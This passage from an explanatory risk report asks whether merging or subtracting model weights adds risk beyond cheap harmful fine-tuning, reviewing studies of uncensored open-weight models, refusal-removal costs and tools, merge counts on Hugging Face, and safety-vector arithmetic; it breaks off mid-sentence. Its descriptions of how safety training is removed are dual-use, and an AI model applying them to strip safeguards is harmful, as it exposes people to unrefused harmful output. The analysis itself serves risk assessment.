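# Does merging or subtracting model weights add risk when harmful fine-tuning is already cheap?

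## What is weight composition, and what does marginal risk mean?

Weight composition means making a new neural network by adding, averaging or subtracting the weights of existing ones. Weights are the learned numbers that determine how a network responds to an input. Most practitioners call this model merging, and developers of language models use it routinely. They can, for example, combine a model that is good at mathematics with one that is good at translation without another round of training. The same arithmetic can also weaken a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. How much this matters depends on its marginal risk, which is risk analysts' term for the risk that something adds beyond what people can already do without it. Anyone who has a model's weights can already remove its refusals by training it a little further, at very little cost.

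### Open weights and safety training

A large language model stores what it has learned in its weights, which are a long list of numbers. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) lists models that researchers commonly merge, ranging from half a billion to 405 billion weights. Developers set the weights in stages. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next fragment of text, over trillions of fragments. The resulting base model produces fluent text and contains many facts, but it has not been trained to follow instructions or refuse them. Further training on example answers, and often on people's preferences between answers, turns the base model into an aligned model. Safety training is the part of this further training that makes the model refuse harmful requests.

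Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, and developers find it hard to remove knowledge afterwards. A model that refuses a question may therefore still contain the answer.

An open-weight model is one whose weights, or parameters, anyone can download. People often call such models open source, but most releases leave out the training data and training pipeline, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) lists base and aligned weights as separate model components, so a developer can publish either or both.

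Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer apply most of its controls. Users can run the model on their own machines, where the developer cannot see what they do, and nobody can recall the copies. Casper and colleagues judge that these users can trivially disable filters that screen questions and answers from outside the model. Safety training is the remaining mitigation that affects whether the model refuses. Tse and colleagues slightly overstate this when they conclude that safety training is the only mitigation of any kind that continues to apply after release, since they also rank filtering hazardous material out of pretraining data among the most durable defences available. That filtering limits what the model knows.

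Safety training changes a model's weights, and anyone who has the weights can change them again. In fine-tuning, a user gives the model examples, measures how far its output is from the desired output, slightly adjusts some or all of the weights to reduce the difference, and repeats. Developers use this process to train models to refuse harmful requests. Harmful fine-tuning uses the same process with examples of compliance instead of refusal, and a small number of examples can be enough to undo the safety training.

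### The arithmetic

Weight composition changes the weights without any of that loop. Song and Zheng trace it to two findings of 2018: that paths of low error connect separately trained networks, and that averaging successive snapshots from one training run gives a network that copes better with new data. The vocabulary most people now use comes from Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. Write $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ for the weights of a model before fine-tuning and $\theta_{\text{ft}}$ for its weights afterwards. The task vector is the difference, taken weight by weight:

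$$\tau = \theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{pre}}$$

It records how far, and in which direction, fine-tuning moved each number. Anyone can then apply it to a model $\theta$ of the same shape:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \lambda\tau$$

The scaling factor $\lambda$ sets the strength. A positive $\lambda$ gives addition, which strengthens whatever the fine-tuning taught; a negative one gives subtraction, which is meant to weaken it. To combine several skills, one adds several task vectors to the common starting point, each with its own factor:

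$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{pre}} + \lambda_1\tau_1 + \lambda_2\tau_2 + \dots$$

Interpolation mixes two whole models instead:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_A + \alpha\,\theta_B, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

At $\alpha = 0.5$, interpolation gives the plain average of the two models' weights. If model A is the base and model B is its fine-tuned descendant, interpolation is the same as addition with $\lambda = \alpha$.

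Suppose a model has only two weights. The base model's weights are (1.0, 2.0), and the aligned model's are (1.4, 1.7). Someone else fine-tunes the same base model for another skill and gets (1.1, 2.4).

| Operation | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Task vector of the alignment | (1.4, 1.7) − (1.0, 2.0) | (0.4, −0.3) |
| Task vector of the other skill | (1.1, 2.4) − (1.0, 2.0) | (0.1, 0.4) |
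| Add both vectors to the base | (1.0, 2.0) + (0.4, −0.3) + (0.1, 0.4) | (1.5, 2.1) |
| Average base and aligned model | 0.5 × (1.0, 2.0) + 0.5 × (1.4, 1.7) | (1.2, 1.85) |
| Subtract the alignment vector from the base | (1.0, 2.0) − (0.4, −0.3) | (0.6, 2.3) |
| Subtract it from the aligned model | (1.4, 1.7) − (0.4, −0.3) | (1.0, 2.0) |

The example shows only the arithmetic. Experiments are needed to find out how a real model at the equivalent of (0.6, 2.3) would behave, including whether it would refuse requests.

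Ilharco and colleagues ran such experiments to make models better behaved. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, a language model from 2019, on highly toxic internet comments, after which 57% of its outputs were toxic. Then they subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. Toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity on ordinary text (a measure of how badly a model predicts it, so lower is better) rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. A random vector of the same size changed neither figure, which suggests that the task vector's direction caused the drop in toxicity. Ordinary fine-tuning on non-toxic comments reduced toxic outputs only to 1.8%. The test used a thousand outputs, so subtracting the task vector cut the number of toxic ones from about 48 to 8, and the model is tiny by present standards.

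Results were similar for their image classifiers on a larger set of tasks. Subtraction cut the largest classifier's average accuracy on eight target tasks from 64.8% to 19.0%, and lowered its accuracy on a control task by under three points. Addition also worked, though models lost some accuracy as more vectors were added. A model with two added skills kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of two separate specialists, and the best model with all eight kept 91.2%.

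Later work has kept these definitions. *Task Vector Bases* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) restates them almost unchanged and points to uses of subtraction against toxicity, social bias and hallucination. But the formula applies equally to wanted behaviours, so a task vector that carries refusals is as easy to subtract as one that carries insults.

### When the arithmetic works, and who did the training

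The operations go weight by weight, so the parents must have the same architecture, meaning the same layers, of the same sizes, in the same order. In practice they usually need a common ancestor as well because, as Song and Zheng explain, the units within a layer have no natural order, and swapping two of them along with their connections doesn't change what the network computes. A network with $k$ hidden layers of $n$ units each has $(n!)^k$ equivalent arrangements, and two networks trained from separate random starts will almost never end up with matching ones. If the two weights in the toy model belonged to interchangeable units, (1.0, 2.0) and (2.0, 1.0) would be the same model, but their average, (1.5, 1.5), would be a different one. Fine-tuning from a shared base largely preserves the roles that pretraining gave each unit, so the averages stay meaningful.

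Distance matters for a related reason. For the midpoint of two trained models Song and Zheng give the bound

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_{\text{avg}}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathcal{L}(\theta_1) + \mathcal{L}(\theta_2)\big) \le \tfrac{L}{8}\,\lVert\theta_1 - \theta_2\rVert^2$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, or error, and $L$ limits how sharply the loss can curve. The distance between the parents enters squared, and siblings from one base tend to lie close together. The guarantee covers only the error that somebody chose to measure. If that measure leaves out refusals, the bound offers no assurance about them.

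Models usually need to descend from the same base to be merged, though researchers have methods for lining up the units of unrelated networks first. Ilharco and colleagues used only models with a shared base in their experiments. When they wrote, over 3,000 models on Hugging Face, the main public repository for models, descended from a single base, so this condition can still leave many models to combine. But a person can normally combine a harmful model only with others from the same base.

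Song and Zheng define merging as working "without additional training", but someone still had to train each parent model. To make GPT-2 less toxic by subtraction, Ilharco and colleagues first had to train a toxic GPT-2. If a person has to fine-tune a harmful parent in order to merge it, merging saves them nothing, because they have already done the harmful fine-tuning. It saves them training only when someone else has trained and published the parent. This does happen with benign models. In another experiment, the same team found 427 compatible models on Hugging Face and tried adding each one's task vector to their own models. The average score on four language tasks rose from 78.1 to 78.6, a small gain that came from training other people had done.

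Even the last step takes some computing resources, though far less than training. Ilharco and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by testing different values on held-out data, which requires running the merged model, perhaps many times. Zeng and colleagues stress that each task vector is also as large as the model it came from, so a person merging large models needs enough storage and memory to handle several at once.

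### Marginal risk

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a broad consensus that people should judge the openness of AI models by marginal risk, the added risk of an open release over existing alternatives such as closed models or other technologies. The fullest account of how to do this comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, who borrowed from threat modelling in computer security. Their framework has six steps:

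1. Identify the threat: which misuse, how someone would carry it out, who that someone is and what resources they have.
2. Establish the existing risk, which is how much of this misuse happens or could happen without open models.
3. Establish the existing defences, technical and legal, such as spam filters or laws against distributing the material.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk, given that starting point. Does the new thing duplicate an old danger, or does it get past the defences?
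5. Ask how easily society could defend against whatever is new, by adapting old defences or building fresh ones.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They applied the six steps to two risks themselves and reached very different results. They found low marginal risk for automated detection of software vulnerabilities, because attackers had long had tools for it and defenders could use the models too. They found considerable marginal risk for non-consensual sexualised images of real people, because users could fine-tune open image models on a particular person and pass the result to people with no skill. These findings date from February 2024, and they expected such findings to shift as models and defences changed. They also applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six of them.

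Kapoor and colleagues mostly compared open models with closed ones or with older technology. For weight composition the comparison is narrower. Open-weight models and harmful fine-tuning exist on both sides of it, and only the arithmetic differs:

$$\text{marginal risk} = R(\text{fine-tuning and composition}) - R(\text{fine-tuning alone})$$

Here $R$ is the total risk in each situation, and nobody has quantified either term. The second term is easy to underestimate because it includes everything fine-tuning has already produced, such as the uncensored models already available to download. A merge that only reproduces one of those models adds almost no risk. A missing refusal is also not harmful by itself, because safety also depends on the setting in which people use a model, as Basdevant and colleagues argue.

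The choice of baseline can decide the answer. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the lack of a shared baseline among the field's difficulties, since developers compare their models with human performance, competitors' models or something else. Kapoor and colleagues also allow hypothetical baselines, and a relevant one here is a world in which fine-tuning no longer removes safety training so easily. A finding of small marginal risk also needs care. The *International AI Safety Report* warns of a "boiling frog" scenario, in which many minor increases, each acceptable compared with the level before it, add up to a large risk that nobody approved.

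Guidance on testing also gives little indication of how much risk merging adds to other routes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for worst-case assessments of open-weight models to consider malicious fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues recognise merging as a route by listing it, along with pruning, quantisation and several others, among the changes that safeguards should withstand.

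Weight composition could add risk by enabling more people to act, producing more harmful models, causing unintended harm, or making models harder to trace to their sources. These four categories are this report's own.

Tse and colleagues sort potential misusers into four groups: ordinary users, who leave the weights alone; skilled developers with a single machine's worth of compute; professional teams; and well-resourced actors on the scale of a model developer. A method with no training step might increase the number of people who can modify a model by letting ordinary users do what now takes a skilled developer. But Tse and colleagues also observe that ordinary users do not need to modify anything, because a more capable actor can strip a model's safeguards and publish it for them. The method would therefore help only people who want a model that nobody has published yet and who could not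 fine-tune it themselves.

Weight composition could lead to additional harmful models even if no new people started making them. Someone might combine a specialised skill with a lack of refusals in one model, or make variants faster than fine-tuning allows. These models add risk to the extent that they are more dangerous than what the same person could have made by fine-tuning, or more numerous in a way that matters.

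For unintended harm, the baseline is instead ordinary fine-tuning by people with no bad purpose. Tse and colleagues and Casper and colleagues both report that fine-tuning on innocuous data can erode a model's refusals, and a well-meaning person who merges two models might also erode them without noticing. Kapoor and colleagues wrote their framework for intentional misuse only, so applying it to accidents goes beyond its scope.

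Tracing matters once a harmful model is in circulation. Open-weight models are often modified and redistributed many times, sometimes across jurisdictions, and Casper and colleagues warn that these long supply chains make it harder to establish who is accountable for a harm. A merge has at least two immediate parents, rather than the one a fine-tuned model has, and they may come from different publishers under different licences. Developers can embed fingerprints, signals that identify a model's descendants, though Tse and colleagues consider these harder to sustain once the weights are public. Any added risk here would be indirect, through slower removal of a harmful model or a weaker deterrent for the person who made it.

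## How cheap and easy is it already to get a model without safety training?

Harmful fine-tuning was cheap by 2023 and has since become much cheaper. In *BadLlama*, Gade, Lermen and colleagues (2023) undid the safety training of Meta's 13-billion-weight Llama 2-Chat 13B for less than $200, and the model kept its general abilities. Eight months later, in *Badllama 3*, Volkov (2024) did the same to Meta's newer Llama 3 8B in five minutes on one rented graphics processor, for less than $0.50, and to the 70-billion-weight version in 45 minutes, for less than $2.50. The smaller model took half an hour on a free cloud service. These costs are upper limits for different models, so they show only roughly how fast the price fell, but the 70-billion-weight model was over five times the size of the 2023 one and cost about an eightieth as much.

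Casper and colleagues estimate that harmful fine-tuning may currently take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, even when a model resists thousands of training steps (a step is one round of adjusting the weights). That is more than Volkov paid because the estimate applies to the most resistant models. Most models resist for far fewer steps. Fine-tuning has consistently removed ordinary safety training within dozens of steps. When outside teams tested defences built to withstand tampering, the best lasted several hundred steps, although the developers of such defences often report thousands.

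These prices may not apply to the largest open-weight models, which have hundreds of billions of weights and need far more memory, because neither Gade and colleagues nor Volkov tried them. The prices are also for a model that tries to answer harmful requests, but it may not answer them well. Volkov found almost no loss on multiple-choice tests of general ability, but he measured harmfulness by how often the model tried to comply, and he warns that a model can score highly on that measure while producing gibberish. He judged the quality of the harmful answers only by eye.

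### Costs other than computing time

Volkov's fifty cents paid only for processor time. He already knew how to do the work, and he trained on thousands of question-and-answer pairs that his group had from earlier papers. Someone starting from nothing needs data, a suitable machine, owned or rented, some skill, and time to prepare the run and test the result.

Data is probably a small obstacle for someone who only wants to remove refusals. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) cites an earlier experiment in which a hundred hand-picked examples and about an hour on a consumer graphics card made Llama 2 comply with nearly every request it had refused. Suitable data is also public. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified 559 datasets on Hugging Face that contain harmful material or leave out refusals and other ethical content. Casper and colleagues consider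 it unclear whether obtaining data is a real bottleneck. It could well be one for someone who wants to teach a model specialised knowledge that its developer filtered out of pretraining, and who would first have to find the material.

Removing a model's refusals used to take more skill. The AI security firm 10a Labs (2026) reports in its survey *Uncensored Open-weight Models* that before November 2025 it required working knowledge of how language models operate internally. This seems somewhat overstated. Lin and colleagues, whose data end in July 2025, found 451 uncensored models whose descriptions mention public tools that make training easier, and Hugging Face runs a service that trains models for its users. Still, a person had to choose a tool, prepare data for it and notice when the result was bad.

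Companies that rent out processors or offer fine-tuning can ask who their customers are, and a service that runs the training can also inspect the data. Casper and colleagues list both checks among the available tools, but they consider reliably detecting disguised harmful data an open problem. None of these studies measured how often such checks stop anyone. A person who fine-tunes a small model on a home computer avoids them.

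People can also remove refusals without any training, by editing a model's weights directly. This is not weight composition, because it does not combine models, and it belongs in the baseline because people can do it whether or not they can merge anything. In late 2025 a developer released a free tool that reduced it to one command. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a report by NPR's Huo Jingnan, puts the time at as little as a few minutes. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told Huo that this was once a job for a senior data scientist at a leading laboratory, and that a laptop costing about $400 is now enough. His company sells safety testing, so he has a commercial interest in the subject, but his description matches 10a Labs' account of the tool.

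For small models, direct editing already offers most of the advantages that a merge might. It needs no training data or rented processor, takes much less skill and avoids exposure to a provider. It also works on the original aligned model, so it doesn't depend on somebody else having made an uncensored parent.

### Downloading a finished model

Most people who want an uncensored model don't need to make one, because other people have published thousands. Sokhansanj found 8,608 repositories on Hugging Face whose names, tags or descriptions suggested that their publishers had altered or removed safety training. (A repository is a page that holds the files of one model or dataset.) The repositories came from 1,303 accounts and had at least 43.1 million downloads in total, though one person may download the same model many times. Demand is therefore large in absolute terms but modest compared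 with the use of ordinary models. One popular aligned model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million downloads by itself.

The typical model in Sokhansanj's collection is small enough to run on a home computer. The most common size was about 8 billion weights, and the most common repository size was 15.8 gigabytes, which fits on a mid-range graphics card. Versions compressed by quantisation, which stores each weight less precisely to save memory, can run on some phones. Downloading these models may also leave fewer traces than downloading the original, because, as Sokhansanj notes, third-party copies do not always require the login that the original developer asks for.

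Sokhansanj tested 20 of the modified models and five unmodified ones on 50 unsafe requests. The modified models complied with 80.0% of requests on average, and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. Only about 3% of the modified models' responses were errors or nonsense. Lin and colleagues put 55 harmful requests to 84 uncensored models and 22 aligned ones and found a smaller difference, with compliance rates of 69.3% and 23.1%. They counted any answer without a known refusal phrase as compliance. Sokhansanj had another language model classify each answer, and its compliance labels matched his own on 99.7% of a sample of 300. In both studies, the modified models still failed to comply with between a fifth and a third of requests on average. Size did not predict which models were most compliant, so a downloader may need to try several.

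The wait for an uncensored version is usually short. Volkov counted 20 days between the release of Llama 3 70B and that of a good uncensored version. More recently, one account that 10a Labs followed used the one-command tool on 72 base model families in 79 days. As a result, there are few popular models that a person would have to uncensor themselves.

Other people also compress the models. The busiest publisher of compressed copies runs a public request system with about 3,000 discussions. People without a suitable computer can pay for access, and 10a Labs describes a commercial service that charges $0.20 per million input tokens (fragments of text) for one of its uncensored models. Taking the original off Hugging Face does not remove the copies under other accounts and on other sites.

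Volkov describes an even smaller download. After fine-tuning, a person can publish only the change to the model, as a file of under 100 megabytes, and anyone can attach it to their own copy of Llama. With the usual kind of fine-tuning, this file is a compressed task vector, and attaching it means adding that vector with $\lambda = 1$. People have therefore long used a simple form of weight composition to distribute harmful fine-tunes, so it makes little sense to count that form as a new risk. The remaining question is what risk more elaborate combinations add.

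### How much of the supply comes from merging

In 2026, 10a Labs reported finding 12,360 repositories of uncensored models and related datasets on Hugging Face. Of these, 3,471 were original uncensored models, 8,164 were compressed copies, 547 were merges and 178 were datasets. Its staff had searched the site with dozens of keywords, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and collected everything that 15 prolific publishers had released. This gave 17,727 candidate repositories from January 2024 to early March 2026. They then used OpenAI's language model GPT-5 to classify the candidates and removed the 30.3% it labeled irrelevant.

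Merges therefore made up 4.4% of the total. That figure slightly understates their role, because two-thirds of the repositories are compressed copies, which add no new behaviour. Without the copies and the datasets, merges account for 547 of the remaining 4,018, or 13.6%, which is still a small part of the supply.

Lin and colleagues found a larger share. They started with 17,104 models, and a classifier labelled 11,598 of them uncensored based on their descriptions and the models and datasets they were made from. Two security professionals then read the descriptions to determine how each model was made, and counted 1,620 trained or fine-tuned models, 548 directly edited ones, 744 merges and 8,647 compressed copies. These counts add up to slightly more than the number of models they could classify, so a few models must appear under more than one method. Merges make up 6.4% of all the uncensored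 models, but about a quarter of those that are not compressed copies.

| | 10a Labs | Lin and colleagues | Sokhansanj |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data end | March 2026 | July 2025 | September 2025 |
| Repositories counted | 12,360, including 178 datasets | 11,598 | 8,608 |
| Merges | 547 (4.4%) | 744 (6.4%) | no separate count |
| Compressed copies | 8,164 (66%) | 8,647 (75%) | about half |
| How they found models | keywords, then one language model | classifier using links between models and datasets | keywords and filtering rules |
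| Check on the models | none by people | tests of 84 uncensored models | tests of 20 modified models |

Part of the gap between 13.6% and a quarter probably comes from timing. Lin and colleagues collected their data before the one-command tool appeared, and the originals people later made with it added to the total that 10a Labs' merges are compared with. The search terms also differed. Lin and colleagues searched for sexual content as well as words such as "uncensored", and some of the merges they describe are for role-play and storytelling.

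All three counts are uncertain. 10a Labs had no person check its classifier and did not measure how many models the classifier missed or mislabelled. Its model data come only from Hugging Face, so they leave out private repositories and Chinese platforms such as ModelScope. It also counted repositories, several of which may hold the same weights. Lin and colleagues tested a sample, but their definition covers any model without adequate safeguards, including base models that never had safety training. The most downloaded model on their list, with almost 20 million downloads, is an ordinary base model from the French company Mistral. Sokhansanj's keywords included "roleplay", which can pick up models that nobody altered to remove refusals. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2026) is a two-page notice on his article in the same journal, and anyone relying on his exact figures should check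 them against the article.

These searches also depend heavily on what publishers disclose about their models. If a merge lost its refusals without its maker noticing, it would not be labeled "uncensored" or anything similar, and all three searches could easily miss it, so the counts reflect deliberate removal much better than accidental loss.

Among deliberately uncensored models, merges seem mostly to inherit their lack of refusals from their parents. Lin and colleagues compared 12 randomly chosen models made by each method with the models they came from. Fine-tuned models complied with 77.6% of harmful requests, against 20.6% for their starting models, and directly edited models complied with 68.0%, against 12.5%. Merges complied with 65.8%, against 62.5% for their parents. One merge complied with 58.2%, which was between its parents' rates of 85.5% and 47.3%. The sample of 12 merges is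 small, and most were built from at least one uncensored model, so the result is weak evidence about merges of aligned models.

However, the most compliant of the 20 models Sokhansanj tested was a merge, and it refused less often than one of its parents, which he also tested. He takes this as a sign that merging can make uncensored models less safe. That may be right, but he also reports that the model involved direct editing, so the lower refusal rate can't be attributed to merging alone.

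### What happened when removal became easier

The growth figures are a reason not to dismiss merging just because it accounts for a small share of the supply of uncensored models. 10a Labs counted about 89 new original uncensored models a month in the 22 months before the one-command tool appeared, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. The tool accounted for none of the new models in October 2025 and 132 in November, more than half of that month's total. Its share was still 54% in early 2026.

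The cumulative number of producers, meaning accounts that had published at least one original, rose from about 640 to over 1,055. The rate of new producers rose from roughly 29 a month before the tool to 92 a month after it. People who used the tool were also more likely to publish again. Just under half of them published only one model, compared with 69–75% of those who used fine-tuning.

The tool saved people effort and let them remove safety training without understanding what they were doing, and the output nearly quadrupled. This didn't require removal to become much cheaper, since it already cost cents for a small model. A merging method that saved a similar amount of effort might have a similar effect, even if fine-tuning were almost free. But it would now have to compete with a single command, which is harder to improve on than what people used before the tool.

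The tool may not explain the whole increase. If it produced about 54% of the new originals, other methods still produced about 155 a month, well above the earlier average of 89. The tool may have produced some of those too, because 21% of all originals have no indication of how they were made, and another 17% indicate direct editing without naming a tool. Releases were also already increasing during the period covered by the earlier average. Lin and colleagues, who included compressed copies, found that monthly releases rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. But Sokhansanj found that growth was slowing by August 2025, so the jump three months later is less likely to be just a continuation of the trend.

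An outside count also shows an increase. WYSU reports that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 directly edited models by the end of May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. The listing may well include compressed copies, so it can't confirm the number of originals, but it suggests that the increase is not just a product of 10a Labs' classifier.

### Supply and use

More models do not necessarily mean more use, but applications involving uncensored models have also increased. 10a Labs searched GitHub, the main site for sharing software, and found 1,643 applications that ran on uncensored models or recommended them. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. Growth sped up in mid-2025, at about the time when a general-purpose registry that lets people install a model with one command matured. The one-command removal tool appeared several months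 later. The instructions for 43% of the applications mention the registry, while 14% mention a direct download from Hugging Face. One family of uncensored models supplied 30% of the applications, which 10a Labs attributes mainly to the family's place in the registry.

This evidence rests on timing and what developers wrote in their instructions, so it cannot prove the registry caused the growth. But developers clearly did not wait for the later surge in the supply of models before building applications. They seem to have used the models that were easiest to install, and most of the thousands of others had little effect on what they built.

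It is harder to say how much of this use is harmful. 10a Labs classed 411 of the applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, in categories such as hacking, fraud and malware, and the rest as ambiguous. Lin and colleagues had two professionals review 229 similar applications by hand and judged only 14, about 6%, to be designed for malicious services, all involving sexual role-play or storytelling. They considered most of the others benign. The two teams used different definitions, and 10a Labs again relied on a language model without human checks, so its 25% figure is best treated as a rough estimate.

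The application figures lower the risk we should expect from the sheer number of merged models. A new merge that stays in its original form on Hugging Face will reach few people. For it to reach more, somebody has to compress it and list it where developers look, and developers need a reason to choose it over an uncensored model they can already install with one command. A useful skill that the existing uncensored models lack could be that reason.

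## What does weight composition do to a model's safety and quality?

A merged model can combine one parent's specialist skill with another's tendency to answer harmful requests. Sometimes both come from the same parent, because ordinary specialists can be much less safe than the general-purpose models that people merge them with. Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024), in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, measured how much of that misalignment carries over to the merged model.

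### Merging with a misaligned parent

Hammoud and colleagues merged two general-purpose aligned models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, with specialist models in biomedicine, science and mathematics. They tested each parent and each merge on 1,733 unsafe prompts, and a classifier labelled every answer safe or unsafe. They also measured accuracy on questions from the specialist model's field. For each of three common merging methods, they kept the settings that gave the best accuracy, as someone who only wanted the skill might do.

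The biomedical specialist answered 48.3% of the unsafe prompts safely, compared with 97.9% for Llama. Merges of the two answered between 82.3% and 89.3% safely, so even the safest merge gave unsafe answers to about 11% of the prompts, up from about 2% for Llama. But the merges answered 74.1% of the biology questions correctly, more than either Llama (68.9%) or the specialist (71.8%).

| Models merged | Parents' safe answers | Merges tuned by hand | Tuned automatically for skill | Tuned automatically for skill and safety |
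|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 and a biomedical specialist | 97.9%, 48.3% | 82.3–89.3% | 79.8–92.6% | 90.7–96.1% |
| Mistral and a science specialist | 91.5%, 64.8% | 72.7–75.1% | 60.6–72.5% | 74.4–78.3% |
| Mistral, a maths specialist and a science specialist | 91.6%, 80.0%, 65.0% | 72.8–76.5% | 48.3–62.3% | 65.3–81.1% |

The automatic methods in the table use example questions and answers to choose how much of each parent to include. When the examples covered only the specialist's field, five of the eleven merges were less safe than their least safe parent. The worst answered 48.3% of prompts safely, although none of its three parents scored below 65%. The methods optimized a score that did not count refusals, so they could choose proportions that damaged safety. Adding examples of refusals made every merge safer, with little or no loss of accuracy, but this requires at least one parent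 that refuses reliably.

The paper's subtitle, "One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch", is too strong for some of these results. The hand-tuned Llama merges were much closer to Llama than to the specialist. They were far safer than the specialist, which anyone wanting biomedical skill could already have used by itself. The Mistral merges did worse, falling slightly below the average of their two parents.

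In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) confirmed that merges pass on misalignment and examined more systematically what determines how much. They made 120 merges by combining each of three aligned models with either a harmless maths specialist or an uncensored model, using four methods and five strengths. They gave every merge 400 harmful requests and counted an answer as harmful only when two classifiers agreed that it was. On a sample of 100 answers, this rule matched their own labels 84% of the time.

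Before merging, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 17% of the harmful requests and Qwen2.5 7B with 20%. Compliance rose steadily as the uncensored parent's contribution grew, reaching 54% for Llama and 61% for Qwen. Merging did not always reduce other abilities, since one intermediate Qwen merge complied with 46% of the requests and still scored 80% on a maths test, the same as the original model.

The choice of merging method made almost no difference: results were within 3.5 percentage points of each other. The starting model mattered much more. Mistral complied with 48% of requests before any merging and with between 51% and 65% after merging with either the uncensored model or the maths specialist, so the uncensored model did hardly more damage than the maths specialist. Merging in the maths specialist seemed to make Llama and Qwen safer, but Ma and colleagues traced most of this to how the classifiers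 scored requests for copyrighted text.

A parent model's reputation also poorly predicts its effect on a merge. Ma and colleagues merged Qwen with two more models whose makers had tried to remove their refusals. One complied with 63% of requests by itself, and its merge with Qwen complied with 47%. The other complied with 21%, about the same as the original Qwen, and merging it in did no damage.

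These results suggest that merging an aligned model with an uncensored one usually produces a model that refuses more often than the uncensored parent. Adding the uncensored model's task vector at full strength to the model it came from reproduces the uncensored model. The highest compliance that Ma and colleagues measured is therefore roughly what a person could get by downloading that parent, and the weaker merges comply less. Hammoud and colleagues' automatically tuned merges show that this limit does not always hold when the parents have different skills. The percentages apply only to plainly worded harmful requests. Ma and colleagues found that models with similar results on such requests could differ widely in how well they resisted deliberate attempts to get around their refusals.

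A person who wants a capable harmful model would more likely combine an uncensored parent with separate specialists. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) did this with Google's Gemma 2 9B in *Layer-Aware Task Arithmetic*, while testing a new merging method. They first used ordinary task arithmetic to merge a maths specialist with a coding specialist, and the result solved 83.5% of maths problems and 64.6% of coding problems. Adding an unsafe model lowered these scores only to 82.4% and 61.6%, which is about five fewer coding problems solved. Perplexity on ordinary text rose from 10.3 to 11.9, a small decline in fluency. GPT-4 rated the three-way merge's answers to 330 harmful questions at 3.8 on average, on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5. They reported no such rating for the merge without the unsafe model, so it is unclear how much the unsafe model raised the score.

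The results were less predictable than those figures suggest. The unsafe model had little effect at the strengths that Chen and colleagues used for the specialists. Leaving out the maths specialist lowered the coding score to 48.8%. Two of the standard merging methods produced models that were much less harmful, with ratings of 2.8 to 2.9, but also worse at maths and less fluent. The choice of method made a difference here but not for Ma and colleagues, perhaps because each of their merges added only one task vector. Some of the methods differ mainly in how they resolve conflicts between vectors, which can't arise with only one.

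### Subtracting safety

Merging of this kind needs an unsafe parent model. Subtraction could work without one if safety training moved a model's weights in one identifiable direction and someone could calculate that direction from ordinary public models. They could then move any aligned model's weights in the opposite direction.

Some evidence for such a direction comes from an attempt to repair models. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, started from the observation that fine-tuning an aligned model for a harmless task often weakens its refusals. They treated the fine-tuned model as the sum of three parts:

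$$\theta_{\text{ft}} = \theta_{\text{aligned}} + \tau_{\text{skill}} - \lambda\,\tau_{\text{safe}}$$

Here $\tau_{\text{skill}}$ is the change that the user wanted, and $\lambda\,\tau_{\text{safe}}$ is the amount of safety lost by accident. Adding the safety vector back with strength $\gamma$ gives

$$\theta_{\text{ft}} + \gamma\,\tau_{\text{safe}} = \theta_{\text{aligned}} + \tau_{\text{skill}} - (\lambda - \gamma)\,\tau_{\text{safe}}$$

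If $\gamma$ equals $\lambda$, the last term disappears and only the skill remains. To calculate the safety vector, they compared the aligned model with an unsafe counterpart that was otherwise similar:

$$\tau_{\text{safe}} = \theta_{\text{aligned}} - \theta_{\text{unsafe}}$$

They tested this on versions of Llama 2 7B that they had fine-tuned for five harmless tasks: following instructions in English, Chinese and Hindi, writing code, and solving maths problems. On three existing sets of harmful questions, adding the safety vector cut unsafe answers on average from 18.6% to 5.1% in models where fine-tuning had adjusted only a small set of added weights, and from 9.2% to 1.5% in models where it had adjusted all the weights. The models kept most of their performance on the five tasks.

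Bhardwaj and colleagues also wrote 550 harmful questions, and unsafe answers to these fell from 33.6% to 12.2% and from 22.2% to 4.3%. This is weaker evidence, because they had used some of the same questions to build the vector. But within each type of fine-tuning, a single vector worked for all five purposes, and it also reduced unsafe answers in Vietnamese by more than 20 percentage points. The correction therefore probably helps with more than particular questions.

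A person could also reverse the sign, and Bhardwaj and colleagues' own description of accidental safety loss is already a subtraction of the safety vector. However, the vector's definition limits what a deliberate subtraction can achieve. Taking the whole vector away from the aligned model gives

$$\theta_{\text{aligned}} - (\theta_{\text{aligned}} - \theta_{\text{unsafe}}) = \theta_{\text{unsafe}}$$

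This is the unsafe model that the person needed in order to calculate the vector. They gain something new only if they subtract the vector from a different model, such as a specialist that someone has fine-tuned from the aligned one. If $\tau_{\text{skill}}$ is the specialist's task vector, then

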